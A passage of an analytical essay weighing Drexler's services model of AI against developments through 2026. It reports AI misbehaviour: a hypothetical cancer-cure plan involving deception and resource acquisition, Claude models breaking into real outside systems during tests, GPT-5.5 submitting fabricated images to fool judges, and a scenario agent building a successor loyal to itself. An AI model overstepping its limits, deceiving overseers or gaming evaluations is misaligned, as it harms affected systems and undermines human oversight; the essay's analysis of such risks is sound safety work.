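Ngo expected competition to remove people as well. Once a chief executive could no longer improve on one AI's strategy or another's execution of it, the company would have no reason to keep them. Narrow systems would merge into one that makes the decisions, perhaps with a goal like maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and thought it more relevant than other threats.

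Drexler argues in section 27 that a system able to make excellent decisions could instead offer several excellent options, and a leader in a hurry could choose among them by instinct. Shah similarly thought people would stay in charge of important decisions at least until AI had helped to cure cancer and end global poverty. He compared their role to his own use of Google Maps, whose directions he nearly always follows after checking that the road is open. Checking need not take a company much time. Ngo answered that a person in this position is only there to stop the system if necessary, and is more like a board of directors than a chief executive.

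Ngo has the stronger argument. Shah shows that keeping a human involved is practical, but a human who accepts nearly every proposal exercises little of the control that Drexler wanted a human to provide. Shah conceded that an AI chief executive would be risky, but maintained that it would still differ from a system that literally maximises a long-term goal.

### A plan to cure cancer

Wei Dai gave a concrete example of the difficulty in a comment on Shah's summary. Drexler expects AI to give strategic advice, so suppose a planning service exists. To get an agent quickly, someone removes the part that makes the service's plans readable to people and optimises the service to write plans for machines. They then join it to a program that executes plans, connect that program to the internet so it can call on other services, and ask for a cure for cancer.

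The plan maker delivers its plan and then stops, as a service should. But nothing in the request rules out a plan that ends cancer by causing human extinction. Such a plan would need steps to acquire resources, keep the executor running and deceive anyone who might interfere. The executor could then treat each step as a separate bounded task. Because the instrumental goals are in the plan, each component can fit the definition of a service while the two together do what Bostrom feared.

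Shah admitted that he had "definitely said the wrong thing" about such a system. He now placed the dangerous subgoals "one level up", in the plan instead of the planner, and felt that this made them easier to deal with, though he could not really say why. He suggested that people could ask for a plan that interprets the request sensibly, and that a written plan is easier to inspect than the inside of an agent. Both suggestions help a careful user, but the builder Dai described had deliberately removed the human-readable stage.

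Dai then asked what would make the combination hard to build. Drexler says in section 13 that a unified agent is more complex than services, but joining a planner to an executor seems to add very little. Shah replied that Drexler would probably not call the result an AGI agent, because nobody had trained the whole system towards one fixed goal and its aim depended on the request. An AGI agent in Drexler's sense would also resist any change to its goal, while the planner's owner can type a new request. This difference is real, but it would not protect anyone from harm caused by the first plan. Shah accepted that Drexler's arguments on the point were not strong enough to convince everyone.

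Drexler had discussed a cancer case in section 28. He quotes a paper by Nate Soares in which a system told to cure cancer might steal resources, fill the biosphere with robotic laboratories or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler answers that it would not be sensible to treat cancer research as one task, because it consists of many jobs, from modelling cells to allocating money. Law and medical ethics already require human oversight of the risky ones, and AI could help by describing each proposal's likely consequences for people. If safe development costs little extra, he writes, unsafe development is best viewed as "a bad-actor risk". His answer describes how a responsible institute would work, which is not the kind of actor Dai was asking about.

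Peter McCluskey, a blogger who also reviewed the report that January, offered the fullest defence. He first objected that Drexler would consider "cure cancer" too broad a goal to be safe, and that people were supposed to break it into narrower ones. After rereading section 27, he concluded that senior decision-makers would have planning services powerful enough to produce dangerously broad plans, and would probably restrict access to them, so the public would get weaker services. He wrote that a self-driving car, Google Translate, an aircraft designer and a theorem prover do not sound dangerous in combination, but he wanted a better assurance than a few minutes of looking for risks and finding none.

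The restriction is McCluskey's inference, since section 27.7 says only that leaders will probably keep their authority. It also depends on responsible organisations developing these services well before anyone else has something equally powerful. McCluskey thought this plausible, but called it one of the weakest parts of Drexler's analysis. His defence makes the model's safety depend on controlling who can use the services rather than on how they are designed.

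In his later essay *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler again argued against using opaque, unitary agents for consequential tasks. He proposed "open agencies", which combine human guidance with AI systems that plan and carry out the work. Open agencies keep Dai's two components and the human stage that his builder removed.

### The period of unopposed preparation

Drexler accepts that someone may build a dangerous agent. In section 32, he describes how a prepared world could live with one, even if it were superintelligent and did not share human values. AI systems would first compete as attackers and defenders in simulations. Where it was unclear what is physically possible, designers would make assumptions that favoured the attackers. They would give the defenders far greater resources and look for defences that held with a wide margin. Governments or others would then install these defences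 before any such agent existed. Surveillance would set an upper limit on the physical capabilities of any untrustworthy party, and security services would act against threats within that limit. Because the scheme relies on greater resources and an early start, it does not require anyone to have worked out how to give an agent good values.

Drexler calls this an abstract sketch, and leaves open how rival powers would come to agree on it. One of its stated conditions is "unopposed preparation". Dai asked where the time for that would come from, and why nobody would join a few superintelligent services into an agent, or use them to design one, as soon as they could. If someone did, the agent would arrive at nearly the same time as the services, before anyone had built the defences. Drexler argues in section 32.2 only that services can come first, and their lead could be as short as a week.

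Shah supposed that Drexler would see little to gain from rushing to build an agent, because it would not be much more capable than the services around it. Dai replied that ordinary police and armies using AI services could then handle such an agent, so Drexler would not have needed a special plan. Shah answered that Drexler had written the section for critics, including Shah, who kept insisting that agents would be stronger.

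That left the possibility that agents are simply harder to build. Dai found a hint of this in section 12, where Drexler says that unified agents require conceptual breakthroughs and services do not. Shah added that every current technique produced systems optimised over a limited period, and that nobody knew how to use those techniques to build one that pursued goals over the very long term. Dai answered that nobody knew how to build many of the services either, and asked why this breakthrough should come last. Drexler's model also includes services that plan long-term strategy, which is the hardest part of an agent to build.

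Shah shared Drexler's intuition that long-term planning is harder in some fundamental way, but said he didn't know why he had it. In his discussion with Ngo, he gave perhaps a 5 per cent chance that there would be both powerful services and enough global coordination to control later agents, but described the number as completely made up.

Dai also worried about the order in which services would appear. A service that judges how disruptive a new technology will be has few past cases to learn from and probably needs general reasoning, while services that invent risky technologies may need only narrow technical skill. Shah agreed that the services most important for safety might come late. In that case, other people would have what they needed to build an agent before the defenders had all their tools.

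## How the services model has fared since 2019

OpenAI published GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report came out. GPT-2's successors were foundation models, large models that a developer trains once on broad data and then adapts to many tasks. By 2023 a single model, GPT-4, could translate, write code, answer medical questions and hold a conversation, whereas Drexler had imagined a separate system for each task.

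That year Drexler reviewed the report section by section and decided that its abstract model still fitted, although the technology was unlike anything he had anticipated. He now argued that a broad model makes specialization easier, because a little extra training or a written instruction can turn it into a translator or an adviser. But he conceded that one system having so many abilities seriously weakened his argument that unified agents must be more complex than services. He also thought general agents might be easier to build than he had supposed, and that someone would probably build them, though he still saw little value in doing so. Language models did not reassure him about AI systems' goals, because they can imitate power-hungry people as well as any other kind.

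His open agency model, from the same period, adapts the services model to this technology. People state a goal, several models propose plans, and other systems criticise the plans and help people choose. Task-bound agents then carry out the chosen plan within a set budget and schedule, while monitors report back. Drexler stresses that these are roles, and that one large model could in principle fill all of them. In 2019, part of the safety was supposed to come from systems lacking abilities that their tasks didn't need. In an open agency, the system that books a flight may also be capable of many other tasks, so safety depends on what its role allows it to see and do.

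### Barnett's example and Hanson's lumps

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett still agreed with much of Drexler's model in 2023, but thought it had missed the economics of foundation models. He had read the report as describing a world in which developers train a new system from scratch for every task, starting with the cheapest. If each task costs $1 trillion to automate this way, ten tasks cost $10 trillion. If a general model instead costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion, the first task still costs $1 trillion, but the other nine add only $9 billion, for a total of $1.009 trillion.

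Separate systems automate one task at a time, whereas a shared model automates nothing until someone has spent $999 billion, and then nearly every task becomes affordable to automate at once. Barnett granted that real progress is smoother, because each generation of models has been somewhat more general than the last. He guessed that it would take between 100,000 and 10 billion times more training compute to get from a model that can automate a few valuable tasks to one that can automate almost all of them. He expected change to be fast if the true figure was near the lower end.

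A large fixed cost also leaves room for only a few firms. Barnett thought a developer a hundredfold behind the leader would have practically no market. Most AI systems would be built from the same few models, so a flaw in one model could spread throughout the economy. However, a few developers would also be easier to supervise than thousands.

Hanson (2019) considered the question of size in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, a month after the report appeared. He distinguished lumps of innovation, where one team makes a sudden large advance, from lumps of tasks, where a set of jobs is so much cheaper to do together that one system does them all. He read Shah and Ngo as predicting large lumps of tasks, and compared this with Marx's prediction that capitalism would end in a few giant monopolies. Economists expect a firm to make the things that need close coordination with the rest of its business and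 buy the others, which limits its size. Hanson expected similar limits in AI, and thought that systems of much greater scope would need more internal structure.

Barnett's shared model is a lump of both kinds. It arises because the same knowledge of language and the world helps with nearly every task, so whoever has paid for it once can reuse it. Hanson gave this little weight, but his reasoning still applies to the customers. A hospital can rent a foundation model instead of making one, so a few model makers can supply many kinds of firms.

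One critic told Barnett that AI was already closer to a single agent than Drexler's readers would have expected, because copies of a model have the same memories and largely the same values. Barnett answered that GPT-4 was a bounded service and did not coordinate with its copies towards long-term goals. That was true in 2023, but Drexler's argument against collusion depends partly on the systems differing from one another, and copies of one model differ very little.

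### General models and specialists

In October 2025 the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. At first, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1 per cent, as the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI打工大排行* (2026). In November Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for its successor in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

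These are general models, and a rise this steep across such varied work fits Barnett's account better than the gradual spread of specialized services. It also supports Shah's prediction that integrated systems would win. But division of labour contributed to the July result. According to 新智元, a separate critic agent opened the finished files, checked them against the client's brief and sent faulty work back until the work passed or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety credited this loop with turning extra spending into better work. One general model did the projects, but the process separated the roles of worker and critic, much as Drexler's open agency does.

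By Drexler's own test, a single black box would count against his view only if it were cheap as well as good. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project, while the other models had $50. The projects were worth about $600 on average. If Fable 5 spent its full budget every time, each acceptable result cost about $930, counting failed attempts, so in July it was not yet cheap even compared with people.

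Fable 5.2 is expensive to run as well. O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, noted that it averaged $26.54 and 45 minutes per task on a different set of tests. He advised engineers to try cheaper models first and use Fable only when those fail. Barnett had expected some specialization to survive because a general model costs more each time it runs.

In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, Drexler (2025) makes an economic case for training many small models. Training computation grows with the number of parameters times the amount of training data. Developers get the best results by increasing the two together, so computation grows with the square of the model's size. The computation for one model of 500 billion parameters could therefore train 100 models of 50 billion, with ten times as many parameters in total, or 10,000 models of 5 billion, with a hundred times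 as many. Large models would coordinate the small ones, with generality as their specialty.

The calculation is correct, but it treats all those parameters as equally useful. Many of the small models would have to learn the same grammar, arithmetic and common sense, which a shared model learns once. Drexler concedes that results have been limited so far, which he attributes to the cost of finding experts, preparing data and coordinating the models. One of his examples is Biomni, a Stanford system in which a language model directs 150 biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. Only some of these contain AI, so Biomni is better evidence for a general coordinator than for a population of specialized models. Specialization still has prominent defenders, including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, who co-wrote *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026).

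The evidence that tasks can be divided is stronger. Pueyo, who writes the newsletter Uncharted Territories, describes an experiment in which researchers used an older, cheaper version of ChatGPT to complete a million-step task without an error. They split the task into tiny pieces and had several agents vote on each one. Voting can greatly reduce errors. For example, an agent that errs once in a thousand steps will almost certainly fail somewhere in a million. But if five such agents vote on each step and their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong only about once in a hundred million steps, and the whole task will succeed about 99 times in 100.

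Shah hoped for this sort of decomposition in 2019, but it requires a task that can be divided into small steps whose answers agents can compare. Ngo's example of writing an essay isn't obviously such a task. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, but copies of one model are likely to share some mistakes.

Drexler says in his recent synthesis, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, that systems with many components have become dominant, as he anticipated. That fairly describes how people use AI. But his 2019 report also predicted that the components would be narrow, and the most capable ones are now general models.

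### Automated research

Drexler's forecast about research has done better. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the direction is clear. AI is taking over the work in stages, without any model having to rewrite itself.

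Claude has also begun to help choose what to do next, which Drexler expected to depend on people for some time. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment in which Anthropic compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude matched the human's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026.

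In Drexler's account, AI improvement comes from many separate services. At Anthropic, much of that work now uses one family of models, which help build their successors. The Decoder reports that the company's most extreme scenario is full recursive self-improvement, limited only by computing power, in which rare cases of misalignment could compound until people lose control. A model used for both research and products may pass its flaws on to its successors as well as to those products.

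### The demand for agents

A personal assistant is an awkward case for Drexler's argument that no single job needs every ability, because it has to deal with whatever comes up. OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots in September 2026 and on 2 December opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. According to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026), Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative, through any accounts the user connects.

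A Dot works for a client, so it is a service in Drexler's broad sense. But it can act without being asked, and looking after a person's affairs has no natural end. It is still very different from Bostrom's agent, since it has no fixed goal of its own to defend. But a leading company now sells general-purpose agents to the public, which reflects the commercial pressure that Alexander foresaw and Drexler thought would be weak.

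Businesses have moved more slowly. Serious Insights' *State of AI 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that 88 per cent of organisations used AI, but that the share using agents was in single digits in nearly every business function. Unreliability may be one reason. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee.

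People also keep much of the planning. In *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. Ngo had predicted that people would drop out once they could no longer improve on an AI's strategy. People were still contributing in these sessions, but the data covers only interactive work, where a person is present by design.

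In *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, Owen Cotton-Barratt, a sympathetic reader of Drexler for more than a decade, lists topics that Drexler's recent writing mostly leaves out. They include the circumstances in which people would want agents and the trend towards very large models that only a few companies can afford. The 2019 report has aged worst on these two points.

### Whether bounded tasks keep behaviour bounded

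Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the company judged the behaviour misaligned because the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment.

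The models were working on set exercises, not open-ended goals. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that they planned to survive or gain power, so the incidents don't contradict Drexler's claim about instrumental goals. But they show how little that claim guarantees. A narrower system would not have been much safer here, since the exercises tested the ability to break into computers. The limit on what the models could reach failed because the testers had set it up wrongly.

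A finished product can also hide bad conduct. 新智元 reports that in one Remote Labor Index project, GPT-5.5 submitted fabricated images of its 3D model, which judges could detect only by opening the model and checking its geometry. Drexler saw scoring a system on its product alone as a way to keep it focused, but this rewards such cheating whenever the judge doesn't look closely. AI judges are a weak remedy so far. Although an AI critic had helped Fable 5 improve its work, AI judges overstated GPT-5.5's success rate nearly threefold when the Center for AI Safety tried them in place of people.

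Time limits also constrain AI systems less as their tasks get longer. According to The Next Web, the evaluation group METR has found that the length of task AI can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months. A system with four minutes to work can do little outside its task, while one with several days has time to acquire resources and use them before the deadline.

Drexler acknowledges such problems in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which lists cheating on scores, deceptive behaviour and human misuse as real risks. He treats them as engineering and governance problems that do not follow inevitably from great capability. He had defended the underlying idea in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), where he argued that training selects models for doing tasks well, not for staying in existence, so any goals they pursue are learned patterns rather than foundational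 drives. The four incidents are compatible with that argument, but they also show that a model can do harm without any such drive.

| Drexler's claim in 2019 | Evidence by late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Specialized systems will do most of the work | General models lead the Remote Labor Index, with separate roles for worker and critic | Wrong about the systems, largely right about the roles |
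| AI research can be automated step by step, without a self-modifying agent | Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's research and development in August 2026, under supervision | Right so far |
| Unified agents offer little extra value | OpenAI sells general personal agents, though few business functions used agents early in the year | Too low an estimate of demand |
| Bounded tasks give systems no reason for long-term instrumental goals | Models on set exercises broke into real systems, without concealment | Not refuted, but a weak guarantee of safety |

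### Alexander's questions and his later views

Current models mostly support Drexler's position on Alexander's question of whether a service could have broad common sense. Foundation models learned a great deal of common sense from text, and people use them every day for translation and other bounded tasks, so broad knowledge doesn't have to come with a lasting goal. But that knowledge has also made agents easier to build, because the model that answers a question can also direct other agents. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists subagents working in parallel among Fable 5's standard features.

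Alexander also wondered whether agents might be easier to train than services. Services came first, because models could learn a great deal about the world by predicting text, without acting in it. Developers then used reinforcement learning to make the same models better at tasks. His fear that agents might arrive unrecognised has not come true in that form, since companies advertise them as agents. But getting services first gave little of the protection he hoped for. Drexler's defences depend on a period when strong services exist without strong agents, and a few years after GPT-4 the same models were serving as both.

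Alexander's last question was whether AI could keep advancing without choosing what to look at. The leading systems now make that choice. Fable 5 adjusts how long it reasons to suit the request, and the agents in the Remote Labor Index decide which files to open and which tools to use. Gwern was right that this ability would be useful, but its success still hasn't shown that a system that directs its own attention must acquire goals that outlast the job.

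Alexander returned to the subject in 2022 in *Practically-A-Book Review*, a post about a debate between Yudkowsky and Ngo. Ngo had suggested that an AI might solve hard scientific problems or propose plans without pursuing goals in the world. Yudkowsky replied that the search for sufficiently good plans is the dangerous part, no matter who carries them out. Wei Dai had illustrated the same objection in 2019 with his example of a plan to cure cancer.

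In 2025 Alexander co-authored *AI 2027*, a scenario led by Kokotajlo, who had sided with Bostrom in 2019. In the story, a company automates its research with many copies of an AI agent. A later version turns out to have goals of its own and tries to build a successor loyal to itself. Much as in Drexler's model, automated research leads to superintelligence, but the resulting danger is the one Bostrom described.

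Alexander reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. He took its warning seriously but found its disaster story needlessly dramatic, partly because in the story a new technique makes one system far more capable almost overnight. By then he saw dangerous agents as a central possibility, but he still expected them to emerge more gradually than Yudkowsky described.
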